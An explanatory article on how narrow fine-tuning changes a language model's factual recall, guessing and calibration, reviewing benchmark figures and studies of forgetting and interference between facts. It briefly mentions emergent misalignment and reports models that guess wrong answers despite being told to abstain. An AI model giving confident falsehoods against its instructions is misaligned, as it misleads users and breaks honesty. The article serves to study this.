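# How narrow fine-tuning changes a language model's sense of what it knows

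## What does it mean for a language model to know what it knows?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, and any facts in the answer come from its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to give it a tone, a skill or new information. Fine-tuning is narrow when the examples come from one small domain or are all of one kind.

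Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the training examples. After learning new facts about one subject, a model may wrongly answer questions about another that it used to get right, or make up an answer where it used to reply "I don't know". These changes look like damage to the model's knowledge of its own limits, but it is unclear what sort of thing that knowledge is. It might behave like a general trait, which a little training can shift everywhere at once, or like many separate memories, each of which changes only when training touches it or something close to it. It could also be a mixture of the two.

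### How training puts facts into a model

Pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge. Developers train the model to predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next in the text more probable. The model usually learns to produce a fact easily if thousands of documents repeat it, but it may barely learn one that appears only twice.

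In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the responses they want and adjust the weights until those responses become probable, whether or not the pretrained model had any grounds for them. Suppose one pair asks where Ilse Vantorre was born and gives the answer "Ghent". Training pushes the model towards "Ghent" even if her name never appeared in its pretraining data. Training on an unknown fact could therefore also teach the model to give definite answers to questions like this.

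Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by training relatively few parameters. It leaves each large weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. Removing *B* and *A* restores the original model exactly.

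In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers rather than training on supplied ones. A grader (a program, a person or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score for "I don't know" therefore affects whether the model learns to guess or abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point and "I don't know" still earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), so guessing beats abstaining only when *p* is above one half.

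Experimenters mostly test what a model knows with closed-book question answering, in which the model gets no documents, search engine or other tool, so the answer has to come from its weights. A single reply is weak evidence because models choose their words partly at random. Experimenters can instead ask the same question many times before fine-tuning and count the right answers. Facts the model could already produce are called known, and the rest unknown. An unfamiliar question is one that needs knowledge the pretrained model lacks.

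### Four measures that can come apart

Take an invented test of ten questions. Six have answers that appear all over the web: the capital of Australia, the chemical symbol for tungsten, the author of *Middlemarch*, and three more of that sort. The remaining four ask who was stationmaster in 1911 at each of four village railway halts. Repeated sampling shows that two models, A and B, both know the six common facts and that neither knows any of the stationmasters. Their knowledge is equal. Their results might still look like this:

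| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known facts | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Willingness to guess on unknown facts | Answers 4 of 4, all wrongly | Answers 1 of 4, wrongly, and abstains on 3 |
| Calibration | States 95% confidence in the six right answers and 10% in the four wrong ones | States 60% confidence in all seven answers, of which six (86%) are right |
| Self-description | "I tell you when I don't know" (false) | "I tell you when I don't know" (true three times out of four) |

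Accuracy on known facts is useful here mainly for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. If Model A answered only four of the six common questions correctly after fine-tuning, the two new errors would count as factual forgetting, which means giving wrong answers to questions the model used to answer correctly. The overall percentage across all ten questions can hide this, since two lucky guesses about stationmasters would bring the total back to six.

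Willingness to guess is how often a model answers, rather than abstains, when it does not know. Model A always guesses, and Model B guesses a quarter of the time. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Model A is better calibrated even though it guesses more, so abstaining more often does not show that a model has a better grasp of its own ignorance. Model A's confidence is within 5 points of its accuracy on the common facts and within 10 points on the stationmasters, while Model B's confidence in its answers is 26 points too low. (Researchers usually average gaps of this kind into one number, the expected calibration error.) Model A plainly has some information about which of its answers are worthless, but it gives them anyway. Users can tell that a stationmaster's name should be discarded only if they also see the model's 10% confidence in it.

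The two models' self-descriptions are identical, so they can't be used to distinguish the model that guesses from the one that abstains. Only a comparison with behaviour shows that Model A's description is false. Evidence of self-knowledge, in the broad sense, covers answers, abstentions, confidence and self-descriptions. A claim that fine-tuning has damaged self-knowledge is hard to assess without knowing which of these changed.

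"Hallucination" usually means a false statement that a model gives as fact, which covers two different failures. One is inventing details, as Model A did with its stationmasters. The other would be a fine-tuned model naming Sydney as the capital of Australia when it had answered "Canberra" before the training.

### Guessing and knowledge in current models

Real models differ far more in their willingness to guess than their knowledge would suggest. The most current comparison comes from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs on new models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions, which an automated agent drew from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question has one short, exact answer. The prompt tells the model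 to answer only if it is confident and adds that abstaining is better than being wrong, so a model that guesses goes against its instructions.

A separate model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. Write *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The hallucination rate is then

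*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The rate covers only the questions the model failed to get right. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and a partial answer or an abstention to the rest. On the invented test above, Model A would have a rate of 100% and Model B a rate of 25%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or belonged to the public set, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones, so rates from 2025 are not directly comparable with later ones. The formula stayed the same (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The revised set has 3,000 questions, and each model is given each question once (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

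On 17 November 2026 the firm put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. (The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting, the Google models at "high".)

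Ignorance does not explain the high hallucination rates. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and Gemini 4 Argon 48%. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65% right, calculated from its hallucination rate of 50% and its net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

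The net score can also be the same for models that behave very differently. Artificial Analysis lists both Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 46. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, so it must have got about 22% wrong, which works out to a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Argon got 48% right and only about 2% wrong. Fable 5.1 knows a good deal more than Argon but makes roughly ten times as many false statements.

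Willingness to guess does vary separately from knowledge, even if the two are not fully independent on a test like this one. In these 2026 figures, the models rank in the same order by accuracy and by hallucination rate (Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Carbon, Argon), but part of that pattern is mechanical. A correct guess counts toward accuracy and drops out of the hallucination rate, while a cautious model withholds some answers that it half knows, which lowers its accuracy. Comparing models with equal accuracy is cleaner, and the 2025 results allow it. Jackson and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at high effort, each got 39% right, yet their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. A model can also be restrained without much knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, got only 16% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%.

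The rate is a good measure only of guessing. Jackson and colleagues attribute low rates to better "calibration", but the grading depends only on whether the model gave an answer and whether it was right. Model A's stationmasters, each given with an honest confidence of 10%, would count as four hallucinations. A falsehood that a model learned from a mistaken web page counts the same as a blind guess. A model that abstained on every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. On the 2025 test it would also have come fourth of the 36 models by net score, although no model actually attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

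A single percentage over thousands of questions also doesn't show how the guesses are distributed across fields. A model that guesses at the same rate in every field could have the same overall figure as one that guesses constantly about law and hardly ever about medicine. That difference is the important one for deciding between a trait and a set of memories.

### The trait account and the per-fact account

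Models from different companies differ in nearly everything, from pretraining text to reinforcement learning, so comparing them cannot show what changes the guessing rate. Fine-tuning experiments can, because they start from one model, train it on a small set of examples and test what has changed.

Suppose researchers fine-tune the cautious Model B on the names of 300 stationmasters it did not know. On the trait account, self-knowledge depends on a general disposition that training on a few examples can change across all subjects at once. Besides being about railways, all 300 examples reward a definite answer where the model had no basis for one. Their small adjustments to the weights add up to a general tendency to guess, so Model B should start guessing about drug doses and court cases as well. The best-known candidate for a change of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning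 on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

On the per-fact account, self-knowledge depends on how the model stores each fact or entity, so changes stay near what was trained. The 300 names alter the model's associations with stationmasters, villages and perhaps Edwardian surnames. Model B may now confuse one halt with another, or invent a signalman. It should go on abstaining about drug doses, because nothing in the training touched whatever makes it abstain there. The two accounts differ on four points that experiments can check:

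| | Trait account | Per-fact account |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the change spread? | To all subjects, by similar amounts | To the trained facts and their close neighbours |
| Does resemblance to the training facts matter? | Little | A great deal; the closer the question, the larger the change |
| How many examples does it take? | Few, and the effect soon levels off | The damage grows with the number of facts |
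| How easily can training reverse it? | A few examples of abstaining, on any subject, restore caution everywhere | Repair has to reach the affected facts or their neighbours |

These predictions are less clear-cut in practice, partly because questions can resemble each other in more than one way. A question about a drug dose has no subject matter in common with a question about a stationmaster, but they resemble each other in form if both are one-line questions that call for a one-line answer. A change that affected all such questions but not longer conversations would look like a general trait on most tests, even though it was a habit tied to a format. Experimenters can guard against this by varying the wording and setting of the test questions as well as their subject.

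The four measures may also have different explanations. Fine-tuning could change a model's willingness to guess across all topics while causing it to lose known facts only in particular areas. An experiment that counted only wrong answers would then combine the two effects.

The prediction about reversal is the easiest to misread. If researchers retrain a model on the answers it lost and those answers come back quickly, the result fits either account, because a fact may still be in the weights even when the model has stopped producing it. The accounts differ on the lost answers that the researchers left out of the retraining, which should also recover if the trait account is right.

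## Does learning new facts damage answers the model already had?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it fail on many questions it used to answer correctly, if the training lasts long enough for it to learn the new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) shaped later work on this effect with *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They use "hallucination" to mean factual forgetting.

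### Four grades of knowledge

The experiment needed a way to decide, question by question, what the model already knew. Gekhman and colleagues put each question to the untuned model with ten different prompts, each of which opened with four solved questions of the same type. For every prompt they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which chance plays a part. That makes 170 answers per question. Their method, SLiCK, sorts the questions into four categories by how many of those answers are right:

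| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | None right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
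| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

"Unknown" therefore means that the right answer never turned up in 170 attempts, which doesn't prove that the model has no trace of it. The label was still reliable. After fine-tuning on other questions, no model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. The scoring is slightly strict because it accepts only exact matches with the reference answer. In a sample of 100 rejected answers, 90 were wrong and the other ten were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference.

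### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions covered 12 relations, such as where a person was born or which label a musician records for. Every training set had 6,142 questions and the same mix of relations, but the share of unknown facts ranged from none to all. No person, place or other entity in the training questions or answers appeared in the test set, so training could not supply a test answer directly.

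Each run lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. By then the model had reached convergence, meaning that it reproduced every training answer. The researchers compared the model at this point with the model at early stopping, the epoch when it did best on a separate set of questions. Early stopping usually came after five to ten epochs.

The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. At early stopping, it had fitted most of the known examples but a small fraction of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples from the training set barely changed its test accuracy. At convergence, removing them raised test accuracy substantially, and the gain grew with their share of the data. Models trained only on known examples lost little accuracy over the same 50 epochs, so training for that long did not cause the damage by itself.

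The damage is clearest when all the training facts come from a single category. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at early stopping, but only 55.8% at convergence. With training on weakly known facts alone, the score fell from 95.0% to 73.5%. With training on highly known facts alone, it barely changed, from 98.7% to 98.4%.

The test set had 2,464 highly known questions, so the model trained on unknown facts lost about 980 answers that had been close to certain. Its accuracy on the whole test fell much less, from 37.5% to 25.8%. A third of the test questions were unknown from the start, so the model had almost no correct answers to lose on them, and its accuracy on the weakly known and unknown questions rose by a few points.

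### How far the harm spreads

Gekhman and colleagues also recorded, after each epoch of each run, the test accuracy and how many training examples of each kind the model had fitted. A straight-line formula describes the results well (*R*² = 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect fit):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the number of known examples the model has fitted, divided by the size of the whole training set, and *U* is the same for unknown examples. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% (36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5) once the model has fitted all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. Fitting the unknown half as well subtracts 4.15 points (8.3 × 0.5), which leaves 36.4%. In the half-and-half run, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence. Both figures are somewhat higher than predicted, but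 the 4.2-point drop is almost exactly the predicted size. The formula is less accurate at the extreme, where it predicts 28.6% for a fully fitted set of unknown facts and the measured accuracy was 25.8%.

The researchers then tested seven relations that were absent from training. The coefficient for unknown examples was −3.0 on these relations, compared with −8.3 on the trained ones, so fitting the unknown half of a dataset would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points instead of 4. Learning where obscure places are can make a model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took the spread of damage to untrained relations as a sign that the model was learning to produce answers without any basis for them, which is a version of the trait account.

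That account does not fit the size of the effect well, since the damage on new relations was little more than a third of the damage on the relations used in fine-tuning. The coefficient for known examples also shrank, from 7.3 to 3.2, so fine-tuning had less effect on new relations, whether helpful or harmful. The test also did not vary the form of the questions, so a habit tied to one-line questions could also explain why the damage spread to new relations.

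Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The smallest lost about 15 points.

### Stopping early and leaving facts out

Early stopping avoids most of the damage without reducing accuracy. It is harder to apply when a training set mixes many tasks, because each may have its own best stopping point. Filtering out the unknown examples beforehand makes the stopping point much less important, but using SLiCK to find them takes a lot of computation. Sorting the full dataset required generating more than 15 million answers.

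Filtering out everything except highly known facts can also lower accuracy. At early stopping, a model trained on maybe-known facts scored 43.6% overall, against 40.5% for one trained only on highly known facts. Nearly all the advantage came from questions on which the model's knowledge was shaky. On the maybe-known test questions, it scored 69.9%, against 60.1% for the other model. Training on facts a model only partly knows seems to help it recall others like them.

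Both remedies work by keeping the model from learning the new facts, so they are of little use to a developer whose aim is to teach them. (Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that a little known material late in training reduces the harm.)

A third option keeps the unknown questions but replaces their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the half-and-half dataset. The resulting model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both at early stopping and at convergence, so it no longer deteriorated with long training. At early stopping it answered only 58.7% of the questions, including about 36% of the full test correctly, compared with 43% for the ordinary model. It therefore withheld some correct answers it could have given, but its wrong answers fell from 57% of the test to about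 22%. The unknown questions evidently do no harm by themselves. This fits either account, because the relabelled examples teach neither a habit of guessing nor new facts that could interfere with old ones.

### A model trained on invented people

Nobody can be sure which facts a commercial model's pretraining text contained. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The test biographies used sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so it could not do well just by memorising the wording.

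The researchers measured the model's loss, which is high when it gives the correct attribute a low probability. The baseline is the loss of a model that predicts attributes only from how common each city or employer is. Getting below it requires information about particular people. A model with a loss above the baseline puts too much confidence in wrong answers, so it predicts worse than it would with no information about individuals.

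During pretraining, the model first learned the overall frequencies, then stopped improving for a while, and finally began to learn about individuals. At that point, its loss on people it had never seen rose above the baseline, because it favoured particular wrong answers for new names instead of falling back on the overall frequencies. This is hallucination in the other sense, the invention of an unknown fact. These confident errors therefore appeared together with knowledge of individuals, before any fine-tuning. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about people in its training data, so its probabilities carried some information about which answers to distrust.

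When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the new training data, a method called replay, reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the early drop.

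Further training on people who had already appeared in pretraining did not cause this damage. In one experiment, 8,000 people appeared often in pretraining and 120,000 appeared rarely. Fine-tuning on the rare group raised accuracy for that group from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the rapid collapse. This agrees with the PaLM 2 result that only unknown examples are harmful, and here there is no doubt about which examples are known.

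The two studies differ on when old answers are lost. PaLM 2 lost them as it learned the new facts, and even the version trained only on unknown facts had lost little by early stopping. In Zucchet and colleagues' small model, old answers collapsed before the new facts were learned. That model had 44 million parameters and had been trained only on biographies, so the speed of its collapse is a poor guide to what would happen in a large model.

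Experiments on the small model suggest where the damage occurs. Language models have attention layers, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table from names to facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning. They then trained a toy network without attention layers on 8,192 arbitrary pairs, and learning new pairs damaged the old ones in much the same way. This suggests that new facts disturb old ones in the feed-forward layers, which fits the per-fact account.

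### How many facts can an adapter take?

LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, so it might do less damage to old answers. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the smallest possible adapters, in which the matrix *B* has one column and *A* has one row. They taught the model between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts and then tested it on 21,036 questions. Before training, they had asked the model each question with ten prompts. It answered 2,732 questions correctly with all ten and 14,373 with none.

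The table counts a fact as gained if the model went from never getting it right to always getting it right, and as lost if it went from always to never. In these runs, the training set also contained one known fact for every new one.

| New facts taught | Facts gained | Facts lost | Lost, as a share of the 2,732 always right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 140 | 709 | 26% |
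| 50 | 153 | 275 | 10% |
| 100 | 264 | 425 | 16% |
| 500 | 748 | 802 | 29% |

Learning a single fact was nearly harmless by this count, but after learning ten, the model lost a quarter of its most secure answers. The adapters had enough capacity, since others of the same size could learn 500 facts almost perfectly. The test set included the facts that the researchers had taught, so those could account for most of the 748 facts gained in the last row.

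Training on ten new facts caused more losses than training on 50 or 100. With so few examples, the model began to repeat certain answers regardless of the question. Adapters trained on ten new facts answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, and the number of different answers fell by more than half. Overused answers account for a quarter of the 709 losses. This repetition is a general change in the model's behavior, but a much cruder one than a new willingness to guess.

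Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing known facts into the training data, but their results only partly support this. With 100 new facts, the model lost 314 old ones after training on the new facts alone and 618 when the data also included ten known facts for each new one. With 3,000 new facts, on a broader measure that includes partial losses, the same mixture lowered the rate at which answers got worse from 0.235 to 0.149. But the model learned only 48% of the new facts, instead of 98%, so some of the protection may have come from learning less, as with early stopping.

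When the model was trained on ten new facts, 30% of the facts it lost involved the same broad kind of subject or answer as the training facts. With 500 new facts, 81% did. This increase doesn't by itself support the per-fact account, because 500 facts cover many more kinds of subject than ten do, so the percentage would rise even if the losses were random.

### Is the memory gone, or only out of reach?

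Gekhman and colleagues did not distinguish facts that fine-tuning had erased from facts that were still in the weights but that the model no longer gave when asked the usual question. Adding a few solved questions about other subjects to the prompt can separate the two to some extent. These examples cannot restore an erased fact, so if the model then answers correctly, the fact was probably still in the weights.

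In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) fine-tuned pairs of models, one on known facts and one on unknown facts. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to convergence on Wikidata questions, the version trained on unknown facts scored 24.8% and the version trained on known facts scored 38.5%. The researchers then added solved examples to the prompt, with the reasoning written out. The scores rose to 39.0% and 42.2%, which narrowed the gap from about 14 points to 3. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the gap shrank from about 9 points to less than 1.

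Much of the missing knowledge was therefore still stored. The recovery is probably somewhat overstated, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for the models trained on unknown facts. They also compared only overall scores, not individual questions, so the regained points may come from different questions than the lost ones. When the models were trained and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, the solved examples helped both versions of Llama but widened the gap between them from 3 points to 13.

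Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions with explanations. The model's score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz with no answer options, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, but its ability to pick out the same answers from a list barely changed. The researchers then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after. In 77% of them, the problem was the form or length of the reply. A prompt with four solved examples recovered 90% of the 300 answers.

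Exact-match scoring can therefore make ordinary changes of style look like forgetting. This probably doesn't explain the drop to 55.8% in PaLM 2, because those models were trained and tested on the same short answers, and the ones trained on known facts kept their accuracy. The result does complicate another of Gong and colleagues' findings. When they used MMLU to test the models trained on Wikidata questions, the gap almost vanished, which they attributed to how different the subjects were. But the test format could also explain this, because MMLU supplies the answer options, and fine-tuning seems to harm a model's ability to recognise an answer less than its ability to recall one.

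Retraining gives stronger evidence that some of the loss is shared between facts. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on old facts fell to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new task. Retraining the model on half of the old facts for one pass also brought back the other half, as the trait account predicts.

A model can recover some forgotten facts without being retrained on them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people who resembled only group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined again.

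Palit and colleagues explain this with a small mathematical model. Each name has an internal representation, or key, made up of a part common to all names and a part of its own:

*k* = √*α* *μ* + √(1 − *α*) *e*

Here *μ* is the common part, *e* is the individual part, and *α* sets how much the keys have in common. A training step on a new fact also moves the model's internal state for an old fact, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The individual parts hardly overlap, so the old fact's state moves by roughly *α* times the average correction for the new facts. If the new answers are all of a similar kind, these corrections point the same way, and the states for all the old facts shift together towards answers of that kind. This shift hides the facts about group A, but the differences between them survive. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift starts to interfere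 with them too, and further training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and do not reverse.

Experiments that directly changed trained models support the explanation. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in the model trained on invented people, and removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in an ordinary pretrained language model. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that undoing some of the weight changes from fine-tuning could improve closed-book answers, depending on the training data.

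Factual forgetting in Palit and colleagues' experiments thus has two parts. The sudden, reversible part affects many facts at once, as the trait account predicts, but it is a pull towards particular answers and doesn't necessarily make the model more willing to guess. The slow part builds up fact by fact, and continued training on the new facts only makes it worse.

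## Is that damage a general habit of guessing or interference between particular facts?

Much of the damage seems to come from interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs old facts that the model represents in a similar way. The best evidence is an experiment in which Kaplan and colleagues taught a model up to a million invented facts about places. The model forgot many facts about real places when the invented places had city-like names, but almost none when they had random identifiers. This is strong evidence against a habit of guessing that affects all questions equally, but weaker evidence against narrower habits. The experiment also did not measure whether the model still said "I don't know".

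### Three explanations

To reproduce the effect that Gekhman and colleagues found, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 facts that SLiCK classified as well known to the model and 8,000 that it classified as unknown. Accuracy on held-out facts that the model had also known well peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the data, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended at 85–86% with the new facts and 95–97% without them.

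Training on known facts alone reduced the model's accuracy on weakly known facts, which it had seldom got right before, from about 16% to 5%. With the mixed training set, accuracy on these facts stayed near 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on well-known facts makes weakly known ones harder to recall.

They consider three explanations for the 15-point loss. The first is a learned habit of answering without grounds, which should do about the same damage whatever the new facts are about. The second is limited capacity, meaning that the model has room for only so many facts and new ones push out old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind. The third is interference between particular facts, which should mainly harm old facts about things similar to those in the new facts. The habit explanation is a version of the trait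 account, and interference is a version of the per-fact account.

### City-like names and random identifiers

To tell these explanations apart, Kaplan and colleagues used only questions about which country a place is in. They made up places and assigned each one to a real country at random. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to a million. In every run the model learned all of them and stayed at least 90% accurate on the known facts in its training set.

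Training on a million facts about city-like names lowered the model's accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while training on facts about random identifiers lowered it by only 0 to 4 points, regardless of how many there were. If the damage came from a shortage of capacity or a general habit of guessing, a million identifiers should have been nearly as harmful as a million names. Guessing predicts this because the model had no basis for any of the answers about identifiers.

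The kind of answer made little difference. In another set of runs with a million facts, the researchers replaced the real countries with made-up country names or random labels. The model lost 38 to 41 points on city-like place names with all three kinds of answer, and about 4 points on identifiers.

The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of the kind found in identifiers. They trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

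| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Similarity here is the average cosine between the model's last-layer representations of the invented names and of real cities. A cosine of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The researchers measured similarity before any fine-tuning, so the training could not have created it. They also trained a simple classifier to pick out cities from the model's representations, and it put the four kinds of name in the same order.

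The representations of held-out entities shifted by about 5% during the first pass of training, whichever kind of name the model was learning. The shift then grew to about 11% with city-like names but stayed near 5% with identifiers.

### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model much like Palit and colleagues'. Each place again has a key, the vector *k*, and each possible answer has an output vector *u*. The memory is a matrix *W*, which is a sum with one term for every stored fact:

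*W* = *u*(Italy) *k*(Milan)ᵀ + *u*(Spain) *k*(Seville)ᵀ + …

To answer a question about Milan, the model gives each country a score. The score for Greece is

*u*(Greece)ᵀ *W* *k*(Milan).

The country with the highest score is the answer. Before fine-tuning, that is Italy.

Now suppose the model takes one training step on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece. The standard training rule raises the score of the right answer and lowers the others in proportion to their current probabilities. It changes the memory by

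Δ*W* = *η* [*u*(Greece) − *ū*] *k*(Bergadena)ᵀ.

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and *ū* is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. Putting Δ*W* in place of *W* in the formula for the score shows how much the step changes the score of Greece for Milan:

*η* × *u*(Greece)·[*u*(Greece) − *ū*] × *k*(Bergadena)·*k*(Milan).

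Everything before the last multiplication sign depends on the answer, and the last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose the part that depends on the answer is 0.1. If the keys overlap by 0.7, the step adds 0.07 to the score of Greece for Milan. If the new place is instead an identifier whose key overlaps Milan's by only 0.05, the step adds 0.005. The model forgets where Milan is once Greece or another country scores higher than Italy.

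With many new facts the pushes partly cancel, because the invented places are in different countries. What remains is like a random walk, so its typical size grows with the square root of the number of facts. The chance of forgetting Milan then depends on the ratio

*m* / (*η* √(*S*/*d*)),

and the smaller the ratio, the likelier the loss. The margin *m* is Italy's lead over the next-best country, and *d* is the number of dimensions in the vectors. *S* is the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared overlap between their keys and Milan's. On this formula, a million new facts do little harm if their keys barely overlap with the old ones.

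The formula also implies that the model should lose its less secure facts first, because their margins are smaller. This happened in the first experiment, where accuracy on facts that Qwen 2.5 1.5B only sometimes got right fell by about 21 points from its level before fine-tuning, compared with 13 points for well-known facts.

The derivation assumes that the keys are fixed, although the representations moved during training, and that every new fact has a different answer, although the experiments reused the same countries. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much.

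The formula gets even that order wrong if its overlap is the similarity in the table. The identifiers have an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, so *S* for a million of them would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 city-like names, *S* could not exceed 10,000, because a squared cosine is never more than 1. The formula would then predict far more forgetting from the million identifiers, yet they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the 10,000 names. The overlap that matters must be narrower than general similarity at the last layer. It might be what remains after subtracting what all names have in common.

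### New answers in the wrong places

In this account, learning a single new fact pushes a model towards a particular answer, so it might start giving that answer to similar questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) observed this directly in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained a model on a fanciful passage about hurricanes that associated joy with the colour vermilion. The model then also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water, replacing answers it had previously been sure of.

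Sun and colleagues wrote 1,320 such texts with the help of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, each built around one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. They inserted a text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, then measured how much more probable its keyword had become in sentences about other things. The increase was largest in sentences on the same theme. A colour word, for example, became much more probable in sentences about colours but only slightly more probable in sentences about countries or jobs. When they spaced the repetitions out, three were enough to produce this pattern.

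How surprising a keyword was in its text before training predicted how much it would leak afterwards. Keywords that the model gave a probability below about one in a thousand tended to leak, while those above that level leaked very little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Rewriting the texts to lead up to the keyword more gradually made it less surprising, and the typical leakage fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by half in the other two. Surprise therefore seems to be a cause of the leakage.

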